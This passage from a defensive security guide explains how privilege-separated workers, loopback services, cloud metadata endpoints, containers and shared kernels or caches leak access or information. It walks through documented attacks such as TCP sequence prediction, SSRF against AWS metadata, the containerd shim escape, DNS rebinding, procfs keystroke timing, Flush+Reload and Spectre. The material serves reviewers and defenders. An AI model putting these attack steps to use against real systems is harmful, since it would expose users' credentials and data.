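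The reviewer should compare each of the monitor's answers with what the worker needs in order to continue. If a yes or no is enough, the monitor should not return a whole record. If the worker needs the record, as OpenSSH's does to prepare a login, the reviewer should assume that an attacker will read it. The reviewer should also check timing and error messages separately from the client's side, because an attacker could exploit CVE-2016-6210 without compromising a worker.

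The privileged process should end the session immediately only if an uncompromised worker could not have caused the failure. OpenSSH's monitor terminates on a malformed or out-of-order request, which a working client-handling process would not send. Wrong passwords are ordinary, so the session continues until there have been too many.

Ending the session can reveal information to the client. OpenSSH 9.9 added an option to close a connection at the first login attempt, and a way to apply settings only to user names that don't exist. An administrator who combined the two would let every client find out which names are real. If the session continues after a failed attempt, the monitor must discard whatever that attempt left behind. Until release 10.6, the server could keep GSSAPI credentials from a failed login and make them available after a later attempt by another method succeeded.

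## Services that trust a network address

A compromised worker that can open network connections may not need the monitor, because it can connect directly to a service that trusts clients by their network address. Processes on the same host normally share its addresses, so the service cannot tell the worker from the program that is supposed to connect.

### Host-based trust in rlogin

Berkeley Unix spread this kind of trust through rlogin and rsh, commands for logging in to another machine and running programs there. A user could list trusted hosts and accounts, and the server then accepted connections from them without a password. In *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), Bellovin treated relying on source addresses as a serious flaw that correct programming could not remove. Fifteen years later, in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, he added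 that only Berkeley's software did this and that no official standard had endorsed it.

Bellovin assumed that the attacker controlled some machine on the internet and wanted it to pass for a trusted one. In one attack he described, which Robert Morris had discovered, the attacker forged a trusted host's address to open a TCP connection. The server sent its starting sequence number to the real host, so she never saw it, but she had to acknowledge it to complete the connection. Berkeley systems raised the number by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for each connection, so she could open an ordinary connection, note the number and predict the next one. She could then send commands to an rsh server without seeing its replies.

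A faster counter would not have helped much. At about 250,000 increments a second, the rate in the TCP specification, an attacker who can predict the round-trip time to within 10 milliseconds has 2,500 values to try. Bellovin estimated that, at five seconds per trial, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of succeeding in about two hours. The underlying mistake was to rely on sequence numbers for security when the TCP specification did not require them to be hard to guess.

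A captured worker on the trusted host sends packets from the host's real address and receives the replies, so it doesn't have to guess anything. Because the address is real, a router that rejects forged addresses doesn't stop it.

Rlogin had one check that would stop many captured workers. *How safe is rlogin protocol ?* (Margolin, 1990) explains that the server accepted connections only from source ports 512 to 1023, which Unix reserved for root. The rlogin program ran as root and always reported the user's real name. OpenSSH's worker cannot use those ports before login, and its root directory is empty, so it has no rlogin program to run. A service that checks only the address is weaker against a captured worker than rlogin was.

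The port check works only if the client machine enforces the rule, and Bellovin pointed out that the rule gives no protection on a single-user computer. Even on Unix, an attacker could make a file-transfer server connect to a third machine from a privileged port. Rlogin was safe from this attack only because the file-transfer port, 21, was below 512, the lowest port rlogin accepted. Bellovin compared address checks to a cheap lock on a file cabinet and recommended cryptographic authentication instead.

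### Services on the loopback address

The loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", always refers to the machine that uses it. Developers run a database or an administration page on this address so that other machines can't connect to it. If they also leave out the password, they assume that every program on the machine should be allowed to use the service. Privilege separation makes that assumption false, because the same machine then runs a component that the designers expect an attacker to take over.

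Outsiders can sometimes reach loopback services without compromising any component. If a web server forwards visitors' requests to a program on the same machine, they all reach that program from the loopback address. An application that fetches web addresses supplied by its users can also allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that she could not send herself. The server is then a confused deputy, misusing the authority that its position on the network gives it.

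The fix is to make the service require proof of identity. One option is a random token in a file that only the intended client's account can read. Another is to replace the network port with a Unix socket, which connects processes on the same machine. The service then gets the connecting user's identity, known as peer credentials, from the kernel.

Bellovin discussed a similar, older scheme in which a server queried the client's machine to find out which user owned a connection. The result was worthless if the client's machine was insecure. With a Unix socket, the server's own kernel identifies the client's account, so the client cannot fake it. The service still has to check that it is the right account. Local tool servers for LLM agents can have the same weakness as any other loopback service.

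### Cloud metadata services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. Software on an instance can query the Instance Metadata Service at 169.254.169.254. The service returns facts about the machine and temporary credentials for the instance's role, which is the set of permissions the customer has attached to it, so customers don't have to store long-lived keys on the machine. The first version of the service answered any ordinary request from the instance. This was safe only if every program on the instance was entitled to the role and outsiders couldn't get any of those programs to make a request on their behalf.

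In 2019 an intruder stole the personal information of 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), she used SSRF against the bank's web application firewall, a server that filters requests to websites. SSRF can make a server send requests to the metadata service. The firewall's role had permission to list and read the files in any of the bank's storage buckets. A superseding Justice Department indictment describes a scheme to find servers whose misconfigured firewalls let in outside commands, and to use such commands to obtain the credentials of customers' roles.

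Two senators and Amazon disagreed about how much SSRF had mattered. Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Wyden's office. They argued that Amazon knew or should have known of the danger and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier. In their letter, they mentioned a public demonstration in 2014 and a researcher's warning to AWS in August 2018, CIO Dive reported. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already written to Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*. A spokesperson quoted in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* blamed a misconfigured firewall and said the intruder already had enough access to use other methods.

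A stricter metadata service might have stopped her if she could only relay requests, but probably not if she could run commands on the server. A simulation of the breach published by the Cloud Security Alliance assumed that she could run commands, but its author did not know how she had got in. Whichever access she had, a narrower role would have reduced the loss, and the firewall did not need permission to read every file the bank stored.

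#### The session token and the hop limit

AWS introduced a second version of the service later that year. In this version, a program must obtain a secret session token, valid for up to six hours, and include it in every later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how the details block different kinds of relay:

- The program must ask for the token with a PUT request, a type that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on.
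- The service refuses to issue a token if the request carries the header X-Forwarded-For, which proxies normally add when they forward a request.
- An attacker using SSRF has to make the server send a PUT request and then put the token into another request. Many SSRF flaws let her choose an address or add a header, but few let her do all of this.
- The reply containing the token has a hop limit of 1 by default. Each device that forwards a packet subtracts one from its limit and discards the packet at zero, so the reply cannot leave the instance even if someone has misconfigured the instance as a router.

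AWS reported that, by its own analysis, the combination of PUT and token protects against the "vast majority" of SSRF vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures. The reasoning is sound for an attacker who can only relay requests, but the token doesn't identify the program that requested it. Any software on the instance can get one, including a captured worker that can send arbitrary requests.

A hop limit of 1 typically keeps the token from reaching a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files and usually its own network. Replies to a container typically travel one hop further than replies to a program running directly on the instance. This limit also breaks containers that legitimately need metadata. AWS's *IMDSv2*, a page about Amazon Linux 2023, gives that system's default limit as 2, to support containers. With that limit, a captured worker in a container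 can obtain the whole instance's credentials unless something else blocks the address.

The first version also remains available on some instances. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) notes that newly released instance types support only the second. For other types, the defaults in AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, as of June 2026, still allow the first version if neither the launch settings, the account nor the machine image specifies which versions to allow. An account setting that permits both versions also overrides an image setting that requires the second. A reviewer should therefore check the running instance, because the image's settings may not apply.

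#### Keeping the worker away from the metadata service

If nothing on the instance needs metadata, the administrator can turn the service off. Otherwise, the administrator can restrict access with local firewall rules based on the user a process runs as, which AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* describes. These rules suit privilege separation because the worker already has its own account. Allowing only named accounts is safer than blocking the worker's account, because software installed later has no access by default. The rules apply to both versions of the service, but on Linux they are lost when the machine restarts unless someone makes them persistent.

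AWS offers ways to block the metadata service for containers that it manages and that have their own network. It has no such setting for containers that share the host's network, because its management agent runs there and needs access to the service. Latacora points out that a container with no network cannot reach the metadata service. Disabling the network also removes the credentials that AWS would otherwise supply for the container's task.

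### Abstract sockets and containerd

Linux uses network namespaces to separate containers' networks. Each namespace has its own interfaces, addresses and ports, including its own loopback address. An administrator can instead start a container in the host's namespace, which is called host networking. Processes in the container can then connect to the host's loopback services just as ordinary programs on the host can.

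They can also reach its abstract Unix sockets. An ordinary Unix socket has a path in the file system, so file permissions and an empty root directory can keep a process away from it. An abstract socket has only a name, which any process in the same network namespace can use. Abstract sockets are easy to miss because they are used for communication within one machine, but access to them depends on the network namespace.

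In 2020 a flaw came to light in containerd, the program that runs containers for Docker and many other systems. Containerd starts a helper process called a shim, which accepted commands through an abstract socket. According to NIST's *CVE-2020-15257 Detail*, the shim checked that the connecting process had effective user ID 0, which is root's ID, but did not otherwise restrict access. A process in a container can have this ID without having many of root's usual powers. If the container used host networking, such a process could connect to the shim and have it start new processes with elevated privileges. Dileo (2020), in *Technical Advisory*, rated the risk as high because an attacker could escape from a common type of container with full root rights.

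The shim checked peer credentials, and the kernel reported the user ID correctly, but the check wrongly treated any process with user ID 0 as a trusted administrator of the host. OpenSSH's worker would have failed the check because it runs under an unprivileged account.

Karp (2020), in *CVE-2020-15257*, announced fixes in containerd 1.3.9 and 1.4.3. Even after the update, containers already running stayed vulnerable until someone restarted them, according to Arch Linux's *CVE-2020-15257 log*. For systems that had to keep host networking, Aqua Security recommended running containers under a user ID other than 0 and using AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, to deny them abstract sockets.

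These measures block access to the shim but not the other kinds of access that host networking gives a container. NCC Group's *ABSTRACT SHIMMER (CVE-2020-15257)* (2020) notes that, with Docker's default settings, host networking already let a container listen to all traffic and send raw packets. Moving the container into its own network namespace removes its access to the host's loopback services and abstract sockets, including any the reviewer has not found.

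### Browsers that reach local services

A browser runs code from strangers on the user's own machine. A script on a public web page may be able to send requests to a loopback service or to a device on the home network, and those requests come from an address that the service trusts. The same-origin policy, which identifies a site by its protocol, host name and port, normally prevents a script from reading another site's replies. It does not block every request, and a request alone may be enough to change a setting.

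DNS rebinding gets around the restriction on reading replies. DNS is the system that translates host names into network addresses, and the owner of a domain decides which addresses its names lead to. The attack takes four steps:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain, and DNS supplies the address of the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the DNS answer for the same name to 127.0.0.1.
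3. The script on the page makes another request to that name, and the browser connects to a service on the user's machine.
4. The name, protocol and port have not changed, so the browser treats the service as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read the reply.

Bellovin described a similar mistake in rlogin, which looked up the host name for a caller's address and compared it with the list of trusted hosts. The owner of an address controls the name this lookup returns, so an attacker could make it return a trusted one. The fix was to also look up the address for that name and check that it matched the caller's.

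A local web service can block DNS rebinding by refusing any request whose Host header isn't one of its expected names, because the browser still sends the attacker's domain in that header after rebinding. This check works only because browsers don't let scripts forge the header. A compromised worker can send any host name, so the service needs authentication to keep it out.

Authentication doesn't help when the local program is designed to accept the message. In 2025, researchers found that Meta and Yandex had tracked Android users through localhost. Scripts on websites sent identifiers to the companies' apps on the same phone, which were listening on loopback ports. This broke the assumption that the browser keeps website activity separate from the phone's other apps. The scripts and apps were cooperating, so only the browser or the operating system could have enforced the separation.

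Chrome now asks for the user's permission before a public website connects to the local network or to the device itself. This can protect old services that nobody will fix, provided the user refuses requests that make no sense. The permission check covers only connections made through the browser, so it doesn't stop a compromised worker in another program from connecting to those services.

### What each remedy does for the database

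In the earlier example, the worker and the billing service share a host, and the customer database trusts that host's address. The table shows how each remedy affects the worker's path to the database, and what an attacker could do by compromising the billing service instead. The billing service represents any component that legitimately holds the credential.

| Remedy | Captured worker | Captured billing service |
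|---|---|---|
| None: the database trusts the host's address | Full access meant for billing | Full access meant for billing |
| The worker may not open new connections | No path to the database | Unchanged |
| The worker has its own network namespace, but its traffic leaves under the host's address | Full access remains | Unchanged |
| The worker has its own namespace with no outside connection | No path to the database | Unchanged |
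| A local relay accepts only billing's user ID on a Unix socket, and the database accepts only the relay's key | Can connect to the database but not log in | Full access through the relay |
| The database and billing authenticate each other with keys | Can connect but not log in | Full access with billing's key |
| A proxy holds the database key and offers billing a few operations | Can connect but not log in | Only what the proxy permits |

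The simplest remedy is to give the worker no network access by default. The worker loses little in this design, because it can receive the client's connection and its socket to the monitor already open and doesn't need to open any others. The rule must cover every way of making a connection, and the worker must not inherit one that already leads to the database. The rule must also account for helper processes, since one that looks up host names for the worker may still carry data out.

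A separate network namespace blocks the worker from the host's loopback services but may still let it reach the database, which can mislead a reviewer. Container systems commonly give a container a private address and replace it with the host's address when traffic leaves the machine. The database then receives the worker's connection from the address it trusts. To prevent this, the administrator has to remove the worker's outside connection, block its access to the database's address, or make the database require stronger authentication than an address.

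Peer credentials work only between processes on one machine, which is why the example needs a relay. The relay must check on its Unix socket that the caller has the billing service's user ID, and the relay's key must be in a file that the worker cannot read. The database must also stop accepting connections based on their address. Otherwise, the worker can bypass the relay and connect directly.

In mutual authentication, which doesn't need a relay, the billing service proves that it holds its key, and the database proves its identity so that an impostor can't collect customers' records. The proof has to cover the whole conversation because, as Bellovin warned, an attacker may otherwise take over a connection after the login. The protection then depends on keeping the billing service's key from the worker. If both run under the same account, or the worker copied memory containing the key when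 it started, the worker can log in as the billing service.

Neither peer credentials nor mutual authentication stops an attacker who has captured the billing service. The kernel reports the correct user ID and the key is genuine, even though the attacker is sending the requests. Moving the key into a separate process, as OpenSSH does with its host key, doesn't stop her from using it.

Only a limit on what the credential permits will reduce the damage. A proxy could let the billing service fetch one customer's details for an invoice that is due, but not run its own queries or export the whole table. The attacker could still request the details of customers who are due an invoice, perhaps working through them one at a time. The proxy must use its own records to determine which invoices are due, because an attacker who controls the billing service could falsely report that all of them are. If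 the database can enforce the same limits on the billing service's account, a proxy may not be needed.

Combining authentication with a network restriction makes sense. A worker that cannot log in to the database can still send data to the code that handles logins, and a bug there might let it in without credentials. The worker can also use up the database's connections so that the billing service cannot connect. Blocking the worker's connections to the database prevents both, while authentication still protects the database if someone later moves the worker or changes a firewall rule.

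## What process metadata and clocks reveal

A worker with no network access can still observe other processes on its machine. Linux publishes process metadata in procfs, a set of virtual files that the kernel fills in when a program reads them. By default, any account can read the metadata of other users' processes and the names of the programs they run. Other files give totals for the whole machine, such as free memory, time since startup and the number of interrupts (signals from devices that need the processor to respond).

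People who share a machine need some of this information. *Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood* (Zhang and Wang, 2009) gives the example of a server with only one licence for a circuit simulator, where a user may want to check whether a colleague is running it. Administrators use the same data to find programs that take too much memory, and standard tools such as ps and top depend on it.

An empty root directory keeps the worker from opening procfs, but system calls can return some of the same information. On Linux, one call returns the time since boot, the amount of free memory and the number of processes. A FreeBSD interface returns the memory sizes of other users' processes without procfs.

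### Keystrokes from a status file

Zhang and Wang showed that an ordinary user could tell when another user of the same machine pressed a key. Their attack used the stack pointer, which holds the address of the top of the memory area where a program tracks its function calls. Linux published this value for every process in a status file. When the text editor vim inserted a letter, it made 17 system calls, and the stack pointer had a characteristic value at each. The attack program ran on another processor core and read the file every 5 to 10 microseconds. It caught only five or six of the 17 calls, but that was enough to recognise a keystroke.

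The time between two keystrokes is a clue to which keys they were, because people type some pairs faster than others. Zhang and Wang trained a statistical model on 45 timings for each of 225 key pairs, then tested it on three random eight-character passwords drawn from 15 characters. With a single recording, an attacker would have to search about 7% of the possibilities before reaching the right password. Combining 50 recordings of the same password reduced this to between 0.05% and 0.39%. The process list also helped by showing each time the victim started su, a command that asks for a password before switching accounts.

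The password test used only three passwords, and the attacker also needs samples of the victim's typing. The timing measurements are stronger evidence, since they differ from the true intervals by at most 2 milliseconds in the examples Zhang and Wang give. The attack caught every keystroke in vim and SSH when processor use was at or below 10%, and three real servers stayed below 3.2% for 90% of a 72-hour period. In Gedit, a graphical editor, it began to miss keystrokes once other processes used more than 2% of the processor.

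Linux now reports the stack pointer as zero to any process that has no right to inspect the target. But Zhang and Wang found another signal on FreeBSD and OpenSolaris, which already kept this value private. Both systems published how much time the kernel had spent on each process's system calls, and for vim that total rose with each keystroke.

### Web pages from memory use

Other users lose nothing when a process's stack pointer is hidden from them, but they have good reasons to look at its memory size. In *Memento* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov used memory sizes to identify the web page another user was opening. As a browser loads a page, it requests memory from the operating system and returns some of it, so its memory size goes through a sequence that depends on the page.

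The attacker first visits many pages with the same version of the browser and records every memory size that appears, along with how often it appears. This record is the page's signature. During the attack, an unprivileged program makes the same kind of record of the victim's browser and compares it with the stored signatures, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score for two records, A and B, is the number of observations they share divided by the number that appear in either one. It ranges from 0 for records with nothing in common to 1 for identical records. The program reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

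Depending on the browser, between 30% and 50% of the front pages of popular websites had signatures that were stable across visits and different from those of other pages. With the threshold set so that no other page in the test set matched, the attack recognised about a quarter of these pages, or roughly one in ten of all the pages, on every visit. Three quarters of the distinguishable pages matched on at least one visit in five.

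These figures are for a victim who visits only pages in the test set. To test thousands of pages, Jana and Shmatikov also paused the browser at each system call, which a real attacker could not do. They repeated the experiment on 100 pages without pausing the browser and got similar results.

Chrome's isolation made the attack easier because it ran each instance of a site in a separate process, so the attacker could measure one page's memory use separately. Firefox at the time used one process for all sites, and the attack became less accurate after the first page.

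Jana and Shmatikov also recovered keystroke timings from scheduling counters, which record how often a process uses the processor. The bash shell waits for input between keystrokes, so its counter rose by one each time the user pressed a key.

Android has hidden other apps' process entries since version 7 (2016). Ordinary Linux installations still show processes' memory sizes and scheduling counters unless the administrator restricts them. iOS gives apps only totals for the whole device, which are less precise, but *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) notes that attackers can still infer a user's activity by combining figures for memory, network and file-system use.

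### Host information inside containers

Containers use process-identifier namespaces so that processes inside can see only others in the same namespace. Each namespace has its own numbering, so a process has one identifier inside the container and another on the host.

In *ContainerLeaks* (2017), Gao, Gu and colleagues looked for host information that is still visible inside a container. Their tool read every file in procfs and sysfs (a similar set of files about devices and kernel settings), once from inside a container and once from the host. If both reads reached the same kernel data, the file was leaking information about the host. They found 21 files or groups of files that leaked in this way, and most of these leaks were also present on the five commercial container services they checked in November 2016.

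A customer could use the leaks to find out whether two containers were on the same machine, which is useful for attacks that require sharing hardware with the victim. The simplest method was comparing a random identifier that the kernel generates at startup. A customer could also start a process with an unusual name in one container and look for that name in the scheduler's debugging file from another, or record free memory in both containers every second for a minute and compare the results. Some of these files could also serve as covert channels, because one container could deliberately change what the other saw.

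Gao and colleagues used another leak, the processor's energy counter, to time bursts of heavy computation to coincide with other customers' peaks. Two bursts timed this way raised the power consumption of eight servers to 1,359 watts, while nine bursts at fixed intervals raised it to 1,280 watts. The comparison shows that the leak made the bursts more effective. It doesn't show that they would trip a circuit breaker, though such spikes could in principle do so.

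Docker now hides the scheduler's debugging file, the list of kernel timers and the energy counters from containers by default, and since 2020 Linux has allowed only root to read the energy counters. Gao and colleagues also reported leaks to the kernel's maintainers, who quickly patched one of the leaks, CVE-2017-5967, which revealed processes' identifiers on the host. But an ordinary Docker container can still read the host's boot identifier and uptime.

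### Process identifiers as proof of identity

Process metadata can also mislead a privileged service that uses it to decide which processes to trust. Suppose a monitor receives a request from the process with ID 4000 and looks up that ID to see which program sent it. If the sender has already exited, the kernel may have given the ID to another process, and the monitor would then check the wrong program.

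Polkit, a Linux service that decides whether a user's program may request privileged operations, was designed to avoid this mistake. After a user entered a password, it could store the approval briefly. It identified the approved process by its process ID and start time, on the assumption that no later process would have the same combination.

Jann Horn of Google showed in CVE-2019-6133 that two processes could have the same process ID and start time, which polkit used to tell them apart. Linux recorded a new process's start time early in its creation and assigned its ID later, and an attacker could delay the steps in between. If an approved process exited during the delay, the attacker's process could take its ID while having a matching start time. Polkit would then apply the approval to the attacker's process.

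The developers fixed the problem by changing Polkit to compare user IDs as well, and Linux to record a process's start time later in its creation. Comparing user IDs stops one user from taking over another's approval, but it cannot distinguish between two processes that belong to the same user.

A process file descriptor, or pidfd, removes the ambiguity because it always refers to the same process, even after that process exits and the kernel reuses its process ID. If a monitor tries to signal a dead process through its pidfd, the attempt fails instead of signaling another process that now has the same ID.

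If the monitor receives a process ID and then opens a handle for it, the ID may already belong to a different process. A parent can avoid this by getting the handle when it creates the child. Since version 6.5, Linux can also give a service a handle for the process at the other end of a Unix socket.

A pidfd refers to the same process even after that process replaces its program or an attacker takes control of it. The process can also pass its connection to another process. The monitor should therefore attach permissions to an account or to a connection that the monitor created, and use the pidfd to track whether the process is still alive.

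### Secrets generated from clocks and identifiers

The warning by Provos and colleagues about the system time and process identifiers applies when a service generates a secret from them. Most programs produce random-looking values by feeding a starting value, the seed, into a fixed algorithm. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can produce the same values, so a million possible seeds give at most a million possible secrets, however long each secret is.

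In 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that Netscape's web browser generated encryption keys from the time of day, its own process ID, and its parent's process ID. An attacker with an account on the same machine could read both IDs from the process list and work out the time to the second from the timing of network traffic. Only the microsecond was left to guess, so a key that was supposed to have 2<sup>128</sup> possible values had only a million.

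An attacker may not even need to see the process list. Between 2006 and 2008, the Debian Linux distribution shipped a modified version of OpenSSL in which the process identifier was almost the only unpredictable input when a program generated a key. There were at most 32,768 identifiers, so anyone could generate every possible key of a given type and size in advance.

A sandbox is a poor defence against this because it usually cannot hide the time. Linux programs normally read the clock from memory that the kernel shares with them, without making a system call that a filter could block. The service should get its secrets from the kernel's random number generator, which uses many sources of unpredictability. If a program keeps its own generator and then forks, the new process inherits the generator's state and needs a fresh seed before it produces any secrets. Otherwise, an attacker who has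 captured a worker may be able to predict what its parent will generate.

Zhang and Wang suggested, but did not test, that an attacker might reconstruct a key whose seed came from keystrokes, mouse movements and network activity by observing those events through procfs. The attacker would have to observe nearly all the inputs precisely enough, which is much harder than reading a process identifier.

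### Leaks that survive hidden process lists

An attacker who can't read information about other processes may still be able to time her own system calls. Separate processes share the kernel's internal data structures, so one process can change how quickly another's system calls finish.

*KernelSnitch* (Maar, Juffinger and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a practical attack. The kernel keeps many of its records in hash tables, which distribute entries among numbered slots. To find an entry, the kernel computes its slot and searches the entries there, so a crowded slot takes longer to search. An attacker can time a system call that searches a slot to estimate how many entries other processes have put there. The difference is small compared with the call's total duration, so *KernelSnitch* amplifies it until an unprivileged program can measure it reliably.

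The attack worked as a covert channel at up to 580 kilobits per second, which would transfer a gigabyte in just under four hours. It also identified websites with an F1 score of 89.3%, which combines the share of visits it recognised with the share of its identifications that were correct. As with Jana and Shmatikov's experiment, that result depends on which sites the attacker has prepared for.

The attack could also recover the address of an object in kernel memory in under 65 seconds. Such addresses are normally unpredictable, like a program's memory layout under ASLR. But if the kernel uses an object's address to compute a slot, an attacker can narrow down the address by finding out which requests share a slot. The address alone doesn't let an attacker in a captured worker change kernel memory, but it makes a separate kernel bug more useful to her.

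Maar and colleagues point out that these channels would exist even on hardware that leaked nothing. Separating the processor's caches therefore would not close them. The kernel could give each security domain its own tables or make every search take equally long, but it would have to do this for each shared structure, and it would use more memory or run more slowly as a result.

*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes an attack through another shared structure, the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory. A program that reads a file can tell from the delay whether the contents were already cached, which suggests that another process has used the file. Linux had restricted mincore, a system call that gave this information directly, but the new attack only needs to time ordinary file accesses, and it works across containers and virtual machines.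 Containers built from the same files are exposed because they may share one cached copy.

Evidence for a similar leak in network ports is weaker. *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026) reports that repeated requests for Linux to assign a port were occasionally delayed, and that the delays seemed to coincide with other processes' requests. The paper suggests that the requests may have been waiting for the same kernel lock, but it does not study the effect systematically or build an attack on it. A reviewer should record it as a potential channel of unknown capacity.

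### Choosing and testing a barrier

An administrator can hide process entries, give the component its own process-identifier namespace, or put a different kernel between the component and the host. That kernel can be a user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor, an ordinary program that handles the component's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. It can also be the complete guest kernel of a virtual machine, which runs on simulated hardware.

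| Barrier | What it hides | What can still leak | Test from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden process entries (the hidepid option for procfs) | Details of other accounts' processes | Whether an identifier is in use, machine-wide totals, kernel timing | Look up a known process of another account, then try to signal it |
| Process-identifier namespace | Processes outside the namespace and their host identifiers | Host files such as uptime, kernel timing, the page cache | List all processes, then compare system files with the host's |
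| User-space kernel | The host's process list and most of its system files | Load on the processor and storage, delays in calls passed to the host | Look for host values, then time calls while the host is idle and busy |
| Virtual machine | The host kernel's files and processes | Shared hardware, shared storage, processor time lost to other machines | Compare startup identifiers, then time computation and file access under outside load |

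Hiding process entries has two weaknesses. Processes running under the same account can usually still see each other. A process can also test whether a process ID is in use by trying to send a signal to it, because the kernel returns different errors for a hidden process and an unused ID. A process-ID namespace prevents this, but the administrator must also mount a new procfs for the component. If the old one remains accessible, it will still show processes outside the namespace.

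Virtual machines protect customers from each other's kernel leaks only if each customer has a separate one. Gao and colleagues note that container services may run several customers' containers inside the same virtual machine. Those containers share the guest kernel, so the leaks between them remain.

The comparison that Gao and colleagues automated is a good first test for any of these barriers. The reviewer runs a harmless program under the same restrictions as the component, has it read every system file it can open, and compares the contents with the host's. A file whose contents differ may still be unsafe, because it may show a filtered version that changes with the host's activity.

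The next test is to create known activity outside the boundary. In the server example, the reviewer could have the billing service issue invoices at random times while recording everything the worker can read and how long its permitted system calls take. If these records predict the invoice times better than chance, there is a channel. To find out whether the channel exposes card details, the reviewer should repeat the test with different card numbers while keeping the timing and number of invoices the same.

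A negative result applies only to the signals, sampling rate and load that the reviewer tested. Zhang and Wang's attack needed thousands of samples in the time between two keystrokes, so a test that read the status file once a second would have missed it.

In the server example, it makes sense to hide the process list from the worker, which doesn't need to see other processes. If even the timing of invoices is sensitive, or if the billing code's running time depends on card data, the billing service should run on a separate machine. A separate kernel on the same hardware would close the leaks through kernel data structures, but the two services would still compete for the processor.

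## Timing leaks through shared hardware

Programs with separate kernels may still run on the same processor, which keeps recently used data in small caches that are faster to read than main memory. Other programs' activity affects what a shared cache contains, so a program can learn about that activity by timing its own reads.

### Learning what another program read

Suppose the worker and the billing service from the server example use the same library, and the operating system keeps one copy of it in memory. The library has a table with an entry for each digit from 0 to 9, and the billing service looks up every digit of a card number there. Caches store memory in fixed blocks called lines, and each entry has a line to itself. An attacker who controls the worker can use a method called Flush+Reload:

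1. The worker removes all ten entries from the cache.
2. The billing service looks up one digit, which brings that entry back into the cache.
3. The worker reads all ten entries and times each read. With invented numbers, nine reads take 100 nanoseconds each and the read of entry 7 takes 20, so the digit was 7.

The worker is allowed to read the whole table, so no access check fails. If the two programs share no memory, the attacker can fill part of the cache with her own data and later check which parts the victim's data has displaced. Both methods are noisy because other programs use the cache too, so she usually has to repeat the measurement.

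The billing service can prevent this leak with constant-time code, which reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the secret is. But that doesn't help if an attacker can get the processor to read the secret in a way the programmer never intended.

### From timing to reading memory

A processor can predict the outcome of a check in a program and start on the instructions that would follow before the check finishes. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results but does not restore the cache to its earlier state. In 2018, researchers published two kinds of attack that exploit this, Spectre and Meltdown.

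In the simplest form of Spectre, the victim program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it:

1. The attacker requests many valid positions, which trains the branch predictor (the part of the processor that makes these guesses) to predict that the check will pass.
2. She then requests a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte is stored.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret byte and uses its value to choose one of 256 lines in another table.
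4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but the chosen line stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads of the table, and the fast one reveals the value of the byte.

*Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann et al., 2023) divides every Spectre attack into three parts: code that exposes data when the processor runs it speculatively, a way to influence that code's input, and a channel that carries the result out. Removing any one of them stops the attack. It is hard to rule out the influence or the channel, so most defences try to prevent the wrong predictions that lead the processor to run the code speculatively.

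Unlike Spectre, Meltdown works without suitable code in the victim. The attacker's own instruction requests forbidden data, and the processor passes the data to later instructions before it finishes checking permission. Related attacks, called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), pick up data passing through small buffers inside a processor core, so the attacker has less control over which data she gets. Operating systems block Meltdown by removing most kernel memory from each process's address space. They counter MDS by overwriting the buffers before switching to an untrusted process.

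### Site Isolation in Chrome

Spectre was a particular problem for browsers because they run strangers' code by design. Chrome used to put pages from different websites in the same renderer process and rely on checks within that process to keep them apart. Spectre let a script read the process's memory without exploiting any bug in the browser.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) considers changing the JavaScript compiler to stop scripts from speculatively reading other sites' data. Some of these changes slowed certain workloads by up to 15%, and new attack variants kept appearing that a compiler could not easily block. The paper therefore assumes that a script may be able to read everything in its own process, and its design moves "data worth stealing outside of the attacker's address space" by limiting each renderer process to pages from one site.

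Separate processes were not enough, because a page can request another site's file as if it were an image or a script. The browser would fail to display a bank statement as an image, but the statement would already be in the process's memory. Chrome's network code therefore withholds HTML, JSON and XML files from other sites if it can confirm the file type. It lets images, media and scripts through because ordinary pages depend on them.

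Over two weeks in October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared Chrome users on Windows with and without Site Isolation. Total memory use rose by 9% to 13%, although the median number of renderer processes rose by more than 40%, from 4.4 to 6.2. The delay before a page first showed content grew by at most 2.25%. The delay when going back or forward to a page grew more, rising 28% at the 25th percentile, from 177 to 227 milliseconds. Building Site Isolation took five years and about 450,000 new or changed lines of code, so its modest runtime overhead is a poor guide to the effort of adding such a boundary to an existing program.

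Site Isolation also protects against an attacker who has fully compromised a renderer, because the browser process refuses that renderer's requests for other sites' data. It does not stop attacks that read another process's memory, and Reis and colleagues leave those attacks to the operating system and the hardware. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Site Isolation has been on by default for all sites on desktop computers since Chrome 67, and on Android since Chrome 77 for sites that users log into.

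The same reasoning applies to any program that runs untrusted code next to other people's data, such as a server that executes several customers' scripts in one process. The reviewer should ask what is in the process's memory, including data that the program's checks would block the untrusted code from reading.

### What virtual machines leave open

Firecracker is Amazon's program for running small virtual machines that start almost as quickly as containers. AWS Lambda, a service that runs short tasks for many customers, uses it to isolate customers from one another. Weissman and colleagues ran published attack programs between Firecracker virtual machines and between ordinary processes on the same Intel Skylake server. They found that the virtual machines added negligible protection against these attacks.

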